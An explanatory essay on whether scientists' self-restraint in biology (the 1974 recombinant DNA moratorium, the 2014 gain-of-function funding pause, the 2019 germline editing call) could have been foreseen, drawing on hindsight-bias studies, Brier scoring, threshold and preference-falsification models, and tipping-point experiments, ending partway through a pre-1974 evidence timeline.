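# Could anyone have foreseen when scientists would restrain their own research?

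## What would count as foreseeing a self-restraint norm?

A self-restraint norm is a shared expectation among researchers that they and their colleagues should defer or avoid a line of work that is already feasible. Such a norm may arise because they fear an accident or doubt that society would accept the result. The best-known examples come from biology and involve three technologies.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms, often so that a bacterium will copy it. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties; the controversial experiments make viruses more harmful or help them spread. Germline editing alters the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so that a person born with the change can pass it on to their children.

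Each technology led to a well-documented attempt at restraint:

- On July 26, 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to suspend recombinant DNA experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.
- On October 17, 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.
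- In March 2019, less than four months after the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, Lander, Baylis and colleagues, in *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, called for a halt to making such children.

The 1974 letter from Berg's group led to a moratorium, a temporary halt to a defined class of work. It was voluntary because the group had no authority over other people's laboratories. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, it was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

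The 2014 measure was a funding pause. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, set out the terms in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). Covered projects would get no new or continuation funding, though the head of a funding agency could grant exceptions. The government encouraged scientists who already had funding to stop too, but did not require it, and laboratories with private or foreign funding could continue.

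In 2019, eighteen authors, including Berg, issued a call, meaning a public request for restraint, whether or not anyone follows it. No global body turned it into a moratorium. Foreseeing the 2019 episode therefore required much less than foreseeing 1974, because it is easier to predict that prominent scientists will publish an appeal than that laboratories around the world will stop.

### Four questions inside "foreseeable"

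Even for a single episode, an observer could have been right about one thing and wrong about another. It helps to ask separately:

1. Would restraint come at all? (direction)
2. Would it be a moratorium, a funding pause, a call or something else? (form)
3. When would it come? (timing)
4. Would the people asked to hold back actually do so? (observance)

Suppose an observer in October 2013 saw a 30% chance of some new restraint on gain-of-function research within about a year. If restraint came, the observer gave a one-in-three chance that it would be a funding pause rather than, say, stricter review of proposals, and an even chance that such a pause would come in the second half of the period. The probability of a funding pause in the second half is then 0.30 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 5%. These numbers are invented, but adding details lowers the probability of any forecast in the same way. An observer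 can therefore see a substantial chance of restraint and still give a very low probability to the specific form and timing it turns out to have.

A forecast that scientists will eventually restrain a field is almost worthless without a deadline, because it can hardly fail given enough years and a loose enough definition of restraint. Whether scientists observe a norm depends heavily on the form it takes. A funder can withhold money from research that breaks its rules, whereas a voluntary moratorium lasts only while each laboratory believes that its rivals are waiting too.

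### Who could have known, and when

Whether a norm was foreseeable also depends on who was trying to foresee it. A public signal is evidence that an outsider could have read or heard at the time, while insider knowledge is evidence that only the participants and their confidants had. In April 1974 Berg convened a small group at MIT to decide what to do about recombinant DNA, and the letter came out of that meeting. Those present knew months ahead that an appeal was coming, but this was insider knowledge, so it does not show that a general reader could have foreseen the moratorium.

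A workable method is to choose checkpoints, which are dates before the event, and ask who knew what at each one. Three checkpoints per episode give a rough picture of how the evidence built up.

| Event | About twelve months before | About three months before | About one week before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter in *Science*, July 1974 | July 1973 | Late April 1974 | Mid-July 1974 |
| US funding pause, October 2014 | October 2013 | Mid-July 2014 | Early October 2014 |
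| Call for a germline moratorium, March 2019 | March 2018 | December 2018 | Early March 2019 |

At each date, only evidence that already existed counts. This rule matters more than the spacing of the dates, but the spacing does separate some very different situations. He Jiankui's twins were unknown to the public in March 2018 but were world news by December. A forecaster in December had to predict how scientists would react to a known trigger (an event that prompts a call or a halt), while a forecaster in March also had to anticipate the trigger, or at least allow for something like it.

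The closest published method to this one is retrodiction, which Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) recommend to historians in *Predicting the Past*. A historian writes down what a closed archive will show, with a level of confidence, and checks the prediction when the archive opens. Checkpoints are similarly explicit, but they lack retrodiction's main protection, which is that the historian does not know what is in the file. Everyone who studies 1974 already knows what happened, and restricting the evidence they can use at a checkpoint does not remove that knowledge.

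Some researchers have tried to build AI language models with no knowledge of later events by training them only on text from before a cutoff year. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used text from before 1913, and they describe other teams' models with annual cutoffs between 2000 and 2024. In principle, one could ask a model with a 2013 cutoff about gain-of-function funding. The options for 1974 are worse because the mid-century series that Luo and colleagues mention ends in 1963. Later information can also leak into these models, and one with a 1930 cutoff correctly identified the US president in 1936. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 2013 does not reliably remove later knowledge either, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). And a model trained on published text could at best stand in for someone outside Berg's circle.

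### Hindsight bias

Such care is needed because people who know an outcome tend to overrate how predictable it was and have great difficulty correcting for this. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect in 1975 in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003.

In the first experiment, students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events. One described the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. The four possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurka victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group learned nothing about the result. Four other groups each read a final sentence giving a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four received false information. Everyone then estimated, based on the passage, how likely each outcome had been.

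Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Students gave a Gurka victory 21.3% when told no outcome and 38.4% when they had read, falsely, that the Gurkas won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

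The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was, and their beliefs about the outcome changed which facts looked like early signs. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students who were given no outcome rated its relevance at 4.28, those who believed the British had won rated it at 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11.

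Two further experiments tested whether people can set aside their knowledge of an outcome. Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, but their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third experiment, with 94 other students, those who knew an outcome had to guess what students who didn't know it had answered, which is more or less the historian's task. Their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

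Replications of the experiment have given mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a considerable effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no reliable difference, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled every comparison. (The atlas describes the two failures in such similar words that they may be a single study.) The size of the effect in this design is therefore uncertain. The evidence for hindsight bias in general is much broader, and *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes findings from many experimental and real-world settings. The same review reports that warning people about the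 bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might. This tentative finding is the best argument for checkpoints.

Hindsight bias can distort histories of scientific restraint. The National Library of Medicine writes that experience with recombinant DNA showed the dangers to be minimal, "as many scientists expected". That may be true, but the account does not say who expected it or when they said so, and later recollection is a poor guide. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the likelihood of various results just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When asked to recall their estimates between two weeks and six months afterwards, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to things they believed had happened. Much of what anyone can learn about insider knowledge comes from interviews and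 memoirs, which rely on such recollection, so a letter or a set of minutes from the time deserves far more weight.

Professional training does not obviously help. Mukharji and Zeckhauser (2019) argue in *Bound to Happen* that historians, too, tend to treat a plausible explanation as a probable one. Each step from a worried colleague to a conference, a letter and a moratorium is plausible, but that sequence was not necessarily the most likely course of events from 1973.

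The relevant documents were also hard to pick out. Risi, Sharma and Watts (2019) studied almost two million US diplomatic cables from 1973 to 1979. They scored each cable by how important its author had considered it, then checked whether government historians later chose it for the official record of American foreign policy. The historians chose 1,723. The scores were somewhat predictive, but across the whole archive the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to be chosen than the lowest-scoring ones. A machine-learning model with access to the full text did better, but it still picked 173 cables wrongly and only 27 correctly. Diplomatic cables are not scientific correspondence, but anyone reading journals in 1973 faced a similar sorting problem.

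### Scoring a forecast

If somebody did state a probability in advance, there is a standard way to grade it. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it for rain forecasts, as Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its usual modern form, the Brier score for a yes-or-no event is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his own figures are twice as large.) Over many forecasts, one takes the average.

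If one forecaster gives a moratorium a 5% chance, another gives it 30%, and it happens, the first scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 and the second scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. The second score is better, though still worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50%. The observer of October 2013 would receive both scores, 0.49 for the direction and 0.9025 for the full description. A verdict on foresight is therefore hard to interpret without the exact question.

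If no moratorium had come, the scores would have been 0.0025 and 0.09, and the 5% forecaster would have done better. Which forecaster was the better judge depends on how often such events happen. If one in twenty similar situations ends in a moratorium, a forecaster who says 5% every time averages 0.0475, and one who says 30% averages 0.11. Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that the expected score is lowest only when the forecasts equal the true probabilities. This holds on average over all cases, but not if one looks only at the cases where something happened.

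Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrate this with a simulation of 10,000 observations. One forecaster uses all the available information, and an "extremist" adds a large constant to that forecast. Over all observations, the extremist's mean squared error is about ten times as high, 6.96 against 0.67. Among only the highest 5% of observations, the extremist's error is lower, 1.61 against 2.12. The biological episodes are this kind of subset, because they are famous for producing restraint or a prominent demand for it. A pundit who predicted a call for restraint after every alarming experiment would have a perfect Brier score on all of them.

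Three cases are also far too few to show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Three cases can only yield a frequency of 0, 33, 67 or 100%. If a forecaster says 30% three times, the chance that the event happens exactly once is 44% if the true rate is 30%, 24% if it is 10%, and 29% if it is 60%, so that result hardly distinguishes a good forecaster from a bad one. Brier compared stated probabilities with actual rainfall over 85 forecasts. For independent forecasts of 30%, the typical random error in the observed frequency falls from about 26 percentage points with three forecasts to about 5 with 85.

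Dividing each episode into more forecasts does not solve this problem. Four questions at three checkpoints in each of three episodes make 36 probabilities, but they describe only three chains of events, and the later ones were not independent of the first. Berg, for example, signed both the 1974 letter and the 2019 call.

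## Can sudden changes in norms be predicted at all?

Three episodes of scientific restraint are too few to show how predictable such episodes are, so part of the answer has to come from theory and from experiments on other groups. Two well-known theories, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter and the economist Timur Kuran, imply that sudden changes in behaviour will often surprise everyone, including the people who bring them about. In a large laboratory experiment, however, a simple model correctly predicted in 23 of 24 cases whether groups would abandon a norm. This result conflicts with the theories less than it seems to, because the experimenters knew things about their participants that nobody watching a real scientific field could know.

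### Granovetter's threshold model

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) considers choices between two options where what a person gains or loses depends on how many others choose each one. For example, a worker who strikes almost alone runs a much greater risk than one who strikes with everybody else. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will go first, and someone with a threshold of 100% will never join.

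His main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0, another 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but everybody else is waiting for at least two others, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises from 49.50 to 49.51, and an opinion poll would show practically no difference between the two crowds. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as "solid citizens" watching a troublemaker.

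In general, let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

because everyone whose threshold is at or below the current level of participation joins in the next step. The process stops at the first level where F(r) = r. In the second crowd that level is 1%, since exactly 1% of the people have a threshold of 1% or lower.

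The jump also occurs without such a neat row of thresholds. Granovetter tried a crowd whose thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. As the standard deviation rises towards 12.2, the final number of rioters gradually increases to about six. Just past that point, the number jumps to nearly 100, although the average person is no keener to riot than before.

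Luck can have the same effect. Suppose thresholds in a city are spread evenly from 0 to 99%, and every crowd is a random sample of 100 residents. The chance that a crowd contains nobody with a threshold of 0 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. Another 14% of crowds contain exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%. Just over half of all crowds therefore end with one rioter or none, while others from the same city may riot on a large scale.

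Average opinion is therefore a poor guide when an outcome depends on a few people with low thresholds. Granovetter admits that thresholds are "difficult to measure with confidence before the behavior actually occurs". They also depend on the costs and benefits of each situation, so a scientist's behaviour in one controversy may be of little use in predicting their behaviour in the next.

He does report one early test on field data. In a 1977 dissertation, David Dozier used records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier estimated how the women's characteristics related to their thresholds in 18 villages, then predicted adoption in the other five. When the characteristics explained more than about half of the variation in thresholds, the model did far better than standard methods, and many of its predictions were nearly perfect. It did worse when they explained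 less. Some of those characteristics could not have been measured before the period began, so nobody could have made these predictions at the time.

### Kuran's hidden preferences

Kuran (1989) argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* that sudden changes are also hard to predict because people conceal what they want. He calls this preference falsification and uses it to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised the world.

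People in his model weigh their reputation against their integrity. Openly joining a weak opposition brings punishment, but publicly supporting a government they dislike causes psychological discomfort. The people who dislike the government most will join the opposition first, and others will follow only once they expect it to be larger. As long as nobody expects it to grow, almost everyone keeps quiet, and their silence makes the government look secure. A small event can then prompt a few people to oppose the government openly, leading many others to join them quickly.

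In one of Kuran's illustrations, public support for the opposition can settle at either 0 or 100%. It falls to 0 if people expect fewer than 20% to side with the opposition, and climbs to 100% if they expect more. In another, no shift in expectations, however large, could start a revolution. Before anything happens, the two societies look the same from outside because neither has any open opposition.

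Even the revolutionaries could not tell which kind of society they lived in. In Switzerland at the start of 1917, Lenin said he did not expect people his age to live to see the revolution, but the Tsar fell that February. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini publicly predicted the Shah's fall but told close associates that the Shah would survive. That December, his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out in April 1979, but the Shah left Iran in January. Khomeini knew his own plans but not how millions of other people would respond. The scientists who planned the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA faced a smaller version of the same problem.

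After a revolution, people can safely describe grievances that they used to hide, and they have good reason to exaggerate how early they turned against the old government. Historians then find plenty of evidence that an upheaval was coming. They also tend to notice the facts that fit their theory. Marxist accounts of 1917 stress the strikes of the preceding decades, Kuran writes, but overlook how few there were in the decade just before the revolution compared with the one before that. Hindsight bias changes how people read the evidence, and a revolution also changes what evidence is available, which makes it even harder to reconstruct the earlier situation.

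Kuran does think that researchers could estimate how vulnerable a society is to sudden change. His measure of "revolutionary potential" is the size of the change that would follow a successful push, minus the size of the push needed to start it, both as shares of the largest possible change. If a 20% push would lead to a 100% change, the potential is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If it would take a 50% push to reach an 80% change, the potential is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. He hoped that surveys comparing private and public opinion, which a German institute was then developing, would let researchers track this number.

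Such a number does not indicate when a change will come. The Russian uprising began on a day when rumours of food shortages, a lockout of 20,000 workers, bored off-duty soldiers and a march for Women's Day all helped to fill the streets of Petrograd. Someone with a perfect survey might have known that Russia was at risk without knowing that the crowds would gather that week. For the four questions about restraint, this means that Kuran's approach could help with direction but very little with timing.

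He acknowledges that he deliberately studies revolutions that people failed to anticipate, and that other large changes arrive gradually or as expected. His cases therefore cannot show how often norms change without warning. The theory is also easy to apply after the fact. Sunstein (2025), in *Preference Falsification*, lists the Arab Spring, the elections of Barack Obama and Donald Trump, and the fall of affirmative action among the events the theory helps explain. It is hard to see what sort of surprise would count against the theory unless somebody had measured private opinion beforehand.

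### Laboratory tests

In a laboratory, experimenters can create the private preferences that Kuran had to infer. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler did this in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2020; journal version 2021) with 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego. They divided the students into 54 "societies", most with 20 members.

In every period each student met a randomly chosen partner, and each picked blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and it quickly became the norm in all the societies. From then on, each student had some chance in each period of starting to earn more from green. Eventually everyone would have gained if the whole society had switched to green. But partners who chose different colours paid a penalty that grew with the number of people choosing the other colour, so the first students to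 try green paid the most.

The predictions come from comparing these payoffs. Let b be the extra reward for choosing one's preferred colour and p the maximum penalty. A student who prefers green, but has no hope of influencing anyone, should switch once the share of others choosing green reaches

0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

which the researchers call the tipping threshold. If b were zero, it would be 50%, because it would pay simply to follow the majority. A larger reward or a smaller penalty brings it down.

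Some people will move earlier because they expect others to follow. If a student believes that switching now will bring the change forward by γ periods, the student's own threshold is

0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + γ) × b/p

At a tipping threshold of 43%, b/p is 0.14, so a student will go first only if γ is above about six. At a threshold of 30%, b/p is 0.4 and a γ of 1.5 is enough. Many more people are likely to have a γ of at least 1.5 than one above six. The researchers ran simulations with plausible values of γ and predicted that societies would almost always change if the tipping threshold was below 35%, and that the probability of change would quickly drop to zero above 35%.

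| What the experimenters changed | Tipping threshold | Societies that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger reward for the preferred colour | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Ten members instead of twenty | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
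| Bonus for those who led the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Opinion poll | 43% | 5 of 6 |

The model was right about 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows, an impressive result and the source of the 96% figure. Half of those societies changed, so forecasting 50% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25, while treating the model's predictions as certainties would have given 0.04. The model also did well when the researchers fitted it to half of the conditions and used it to predict the others. However, they judged success by people's choices in the last five periods, so this was mainly a test of whether a society would change by a deadline, and a weaker test of whether anyone could predict when.

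The other 30 societies all had a tipping threshold of 43%. No baseline society had changed at that threshold, yet 16 of these did, so a forecaster who applied the 35% rule to all 30 would have been wrong more than half the time. The researchers attribute the difference to what participants expected from one another, which their model can account for through γ. But a field observer would have to measure those expectations in advance, and people may hide or misjudge them.

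The fourth row is worrying for any community that polices itself. Students who could set the penalty for mismatches set it too high, and many raised it after a costly mismatch. Five of their six societies kept a norm that had become bad for nearly everyone.

The experimenters had several advantages over anyone trying to forecast a change in scientific norms. They had chosen the reward and the penalty, so they didn't have to estimate them. They knew how many people were involved, what the two options were and how quickly preferences would shift. They had also told the students how preferences would shift, so widespread ignorance of what others wanted could not be the reason for failure. And they could run the same situation six times. In an article for VoxEU, the three researchers say that historical data clearly show sudden changes but not which models can predict them.

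An earlier experiment tested how large a determined minority has to be to change a group's convention. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. Randomly chosen pairs tried to give the same name to a picture of a face, earning money if they matched and losing it if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, only 6% of the other members on average were using the new name at the end. In the five where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the others adopted it. Two of the groups differed by only one confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with more.

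Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. Scientists can be much more attached to their experiments than participants were to the name of a face. Real campaigners also sometimes waver, which the confederates never did. Andreoni and colleagues found that their model correctly predicted the outcome in all of these groups, which suggests that the general mechanism is sound even if the percentage changes with the setting.

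### Do the models fit scientific communities?

Only a few laboratories may be able to do a controversial experiment, and small groups are particularly hard to predict. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) repeated Granovetter's calculations for his critical case, in which thresholds have a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, but let people occasionally act against their thresholds. With strict thresholds, a quarter of their simulated groups of 100 reached almost full participation and the rest stalled. With a little randomness in individual behaviour, all the groups reached full participation within 25 steps, because someone eventually bridged each gap between thresholds. Groups of 1,000 needed only ten steps, but the outcome in groups of ten was still highly unpredictable after 100. This is consistent with the colour experiment, in which three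 ten-member societies changed and three did not.

This finding makes Granovetter's pessimism less convincing for large populations but more convincing for a specialised research field. Macy and Evtushenko also conclude that when a movement unexpectedly fails, the likely cause is who happened to be in the group, and when one unexpectedly succeeds, the cause is more likely to be someone acting out of character. An outsider can't easily see either cause in advance.

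However, members of a small field can talk to each other. In Granovetter's second crowd, the riot stopped at one person. If that person and the two people with a threshold of 2 agree to act together, each has two companions, which is enough to meet all their thresholds. The person with a threshold of 3 then joins them, and the rest of the crowd follows. A jointly signed letter can start a moratorium in the same way. Outsiders can't tell from the field's public behavior whether three people are discussing such a letter, so a few private conversations can give an insider a large advantage in predicting the change.

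Known leaders increase that advantage. Kuran weights each person by their influence, so a small but powerful group can bring about a revolution. In a field of 20 laboratories, for example, five leading ones might have a weight of 12% each, with the other fifteen sharing the remaining 40% equally. If the tipping point is 25% of the total weight, two leading laboratories and one ordinary one would reach it. If no leading laboratory joined, it would take ten ordinary ones. Someone who knew the five leaders' private views would know much of what mattered, while a survey that counted every scientist equally could be badly misleading.

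Funders and journals can change everyone's incentives at once. In the colour experiment, lowering the tipping threshold from 43% to 30% required nearly tripling the reward relative to the penalty. A journal that refuses to publish certain results, or a funder that withholds money, might have a comparable effect without persuading any scientists. Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people on a street all put up umbrellas when it starts to rain. They are responding to the rain and hardly to each other, so a threshold model adds little. Researchers who stop because their grant has stopped are in a similar position, so foreseeing a funding pause requires predicting what a few officials will decide.

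Research also differs from the experiments because holding back can become less attractive as more people do it. In the colour experiment, the penalty for choosing green disappeared once everyone had switched, but in a moratorium, the last laboratory still working may have a discovery all to itself. A scientist might be willing to stop when half the field has stopped, but tempted to resume when almost all competitors have. Granovetter's basic model excludes this possibility by assuming that once enough others have joined, joining remains worthwhile however many more do so. Without that assumption, he writes, participation may never reach a stable level.

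Even if nobody is tempted in this way, a moratorium can unravel. Suppose ten laboratories have all stopped, and each will hold back only while a certain number of the others do. These thresholds run from 0 to 9. If the laboratory with threshold 9 resumes, each of the others still sees eight holding back, so none has a reason to change. If the laboratory with threshold 5 resumes, those with thresholds of 9, 8, 7 and 6 follow in turn, and only five keep holding back. If the most committed laboratory, with threshold 0, resumes, all the others eventually do too. Whether a norm is observed can therefore depend on who breaks it first, and the damage is greatest when the founders do.

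In real communities, participation often settles somewhere between nobody and everybody. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* accounts for this by separating people who are certain to act from those who might. This seems realistic for research, since some scientists will avoid an experiment whatever their colleagues do and others will never agree to stop. A forecaster would want to know the size of both groups before considering everyone else's thresholds.

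### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Unlike a rain forecast, a forecast about scientists may affect what it predicts, because scientists who learn of it may change what they expect from their colleagues.

In Kuran's example, where the boundary is 20%, a respected forecaster might announce that 15% of a field will publicly support a halt. If everyone believes this, support collapses to zero, so the forecast was too high. If the forecaster says 25% instead, everyone joins, so the forecast was too low. But a forecast of 0% or 100% would come true if people believed it. (A forecast of exactly 20% could also come true, but the slightest disturbance would upset it.) Two forecasters could therefore make opposite predictions and each be right if scientists believed them. In that case, accuracy would be better evidence of a forecaster's influence than of their understanding of the field.

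The colour experiment provides some evidence that information of this kind matters. In one condition, students voted in period 14 on which colour they preferred, when a clear majority was likely to want green. In another, the instructions described how preferences had developed in other societies. Nine of the twelve societies in these two conditions changed, compared with none of the six in the baseline. (The VoxEU article gives ten of twelve.) A credible prediction that most virologists would accept a halt would give virologists much the same information as a poll.

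Information can also discourage people. Students who received faster feedback tried to start a change less often than those in the baseline, apparently because they soon saw that most others were still choosing blue. A pessimistic forecast about a moratorium might likewise stop potential supporters from speaking up.

Other actors may also respond to a prediction. Kuran points out that announcing a high revolutionary potential could set off a revolution or lead the government to prevent one. Similarly, a prediction that scientists are about to call for a moratorium might encourage them to do so. It might also persuade a funder to tighten its rules first, so that no call comes. In that case, the prediction would score poorly even if the forecaster had judged the mood of the field correctly.

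How much a forecast affects participation depends on who reads it and whether they believe it. A sealed prediction, or a probability posted on a website biologists don't visit, should leave participation unchanged, so it is a cleaner test of foresight. Public predictions by prominent scientists are harder to judge, because saying that colleagues will soon hold back also puts pressure on them to do so.

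## What could observers have known before the 1974 recombinant DNA moratorium?

By late 1973, any reader of *Science* could have learned that molecular biologists were worried about recombinant DNA and wanted a committee to study the risks, but almost nobody could have known that eleven of them would soon ask scientists worldwide to stop some of the work. Even Paul Berg and the colleagues who drafted the request only decided to make it on April 17, 1974, three months before it became public. Concern had been building for about three years, but most of the evidence stayed within the field, and the published warnings were mainly about other dangers.

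| Date | Event | Who could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 to 1972 | Scientists and ethicists warn in print about genetic engineering of people | Public signal |
| June 1971 | A colleague phones Berg to object to an experiment with a tumour virus | Insider knowledge |
| Late 1971 | Berg postpones the experiment | Insider knowledge |
| September 1972 | A workshop in Basel discusses the hazards of hybrid DNA | Insider knowledge |
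| November 1972 | A journal publishes an easy way to join DNA | Public signal, for specialists |
| January 1973 | A conference reviews the dangers of tumour viruses | Insider knowledge until the proceedings came out |
| June 1973 | The Gordon Conference votes to ask for a study of the hazards | Insider knowledge |
| September 1973 | *Science* prints the conference's letter | Public signal |
| October 1973 | Researchers copy toad DNA in bacteria | Insider knowledge until May 1974 |
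| April 17, 1974 | Berg's group meets at MIT and decides to call for a halt | Insider knowledge |
| July 18, 1974 | The group announces its request at a press conference | Public signal |

### Warnings about altering people

In August 1967 the biochemist Marshall Nirenberg wrote in *Science* that people might be able to reprogram their own cells long before they could judge the long-term consequences. He argued that they must refrain from doing so until they had enough wisdom to use this ability well. In November 1969 Jonathan Beckwith and James Shapiro of Harvard isolated a single bacterial gene and warned the public about where such work could lead. The *New York Times* took up the theme that December under the title "Playing with Biological Fire", according to a historian's account of the period, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). Two years later the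 bioethicist Leon Kass asked in a medical journal whether in vitro fertilisation (IVF) amounted to unethical experiments on the unborn.

The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972), an overview prepared for a subcommittee of the House of Representatives, noted that the most vocal critics were biomedical researchers, ethicists and philosophers, while the general public had not yet reacted in a concerted way. It also cited a May 1972 editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that called for a moratorium on implanting IVF embryos in women. A reader could therefore have known, two years before the recombinant DNA letter, that much of the pressure for caution came from within science and that a leading medical journal had called for a moratorium on a type of experiment.

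A reader before 1974 would have had much less help in guessing which experiments scientists would stop. The debate until then was about test-tube babies, cloned people and altered human genes, while the worry in 1974 was that a laboratory bacterium might pick up dangerous genes and spread them. A 1968 London forecast, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, did mention accidental "molecular engineering", but the suspected causes were medicines and food additives.

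The public debate also did not show that biologists were likely to support restraint. When James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, warned Congress about human cloning in 1971, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg replied that untested chemicals in food, water and air deserved more immediate attention. Bernard Davis of Harvard Medical School complained that exaggerated fears had already affected research funding. The main proposal in Congress was a national advisory commission, which the Senate approved unanimously and the House never considered. A forecaster relying on these sources might well have expected any future restraint to take the form of a government commission.

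### Berg gives up an experiment

The concern that led to the moratorium began with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and can make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Berg's group at Stanford hoped to use it to carry genes into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a standard laboratory bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. In June 1971 she described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed and phoned Berg on June 28.

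In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991), a former director of the NIH, describes Pollack's objection that if the virus turned out to cause cancer in people, Berg would have put its genes into an organism that could live inside them. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". According to Yi, Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted Lederberg and others and suspended this line of work in late 1971. Mertz, who had taken a class at MIT that covered the medical, eugenic and military uses of gene manipulation, also had doubts and told Berg that she would not pursue her original project.

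The laboratory did not stop making recombinant DNA. In October 1971 Berg's colleague David Jackson joined SV40 to bacterial DNA in a test tube, and the group published the result the following year. What they gave up was putting the hybrid into living cells. (The National Library of Medicine writes that Berg had not planned to put it into bacteria, but this was exactly what Mertz had described to Pollack's class.)

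Berg's decision is the best evidence that the moratorium was foreseeable, because he had already stopped when he asked others to do so in 1974. At a meeting on tumour viruses in August 1972, an audience member asked Mertz whether she had put her newest SV40 hybrids into *E. coli*. She replied that she had destroyed them in an autoclave, a steam steriliser, because of the possible hazard. The specialists in the room therefore heard about the restraint, though newspaper readers would not have known of it.

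Still, it took a direct appeal and months of consultation to get one scientist to give up one experiment in his own laboratory. Asking strangers to do the same was a much bigger step. Yi argues that giving up the experiment also created an opening for Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, who went on to clone genes with less worrying material. Mertz might otherwise have been first. An observer in 1973 could have concluded either that it is foolish to hold back alone or that everybody should hold back together. Berg eventually proposed that everybody hold back, but nothing suggests he did so because he had lost the race.

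By August 1971, Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the NIH, had found hybrids of SV40 and a human respiratory virus that could reproduce by themselves. He was reluctant to share them unless the recipients acknowledged the hazards and took precautions. That month Watson, by then director of Cold Spring Harbor, confronted him and listed ways to force him to hand them over. Lewis sent samples the next month, but he also pressed his superiors to require a written agreement for such viruses, and Fredrickson reports that the NIH eventually introduced such precautions. A person who knew this story might have expected rules on sharing material but no halt to research, and would hardly have expected Watson to sign a call for restraint, as he later did.

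### From Basel to New Hampshire

In 1972, joining DNA became much easier. Boyer's laboratory had isolated EcoRI, a restriction enzyme, which is a protein that cuts DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs. EcoRI left "sticky" ends, so any two pieces of DNA it cut would readily attach to each other, whatever species they came from. Mertz and Ronald Davis, also at Stanford, published this discovery in November 1972. The article was a public signal, but only someone trained in biochemistry was likely to recognise it.

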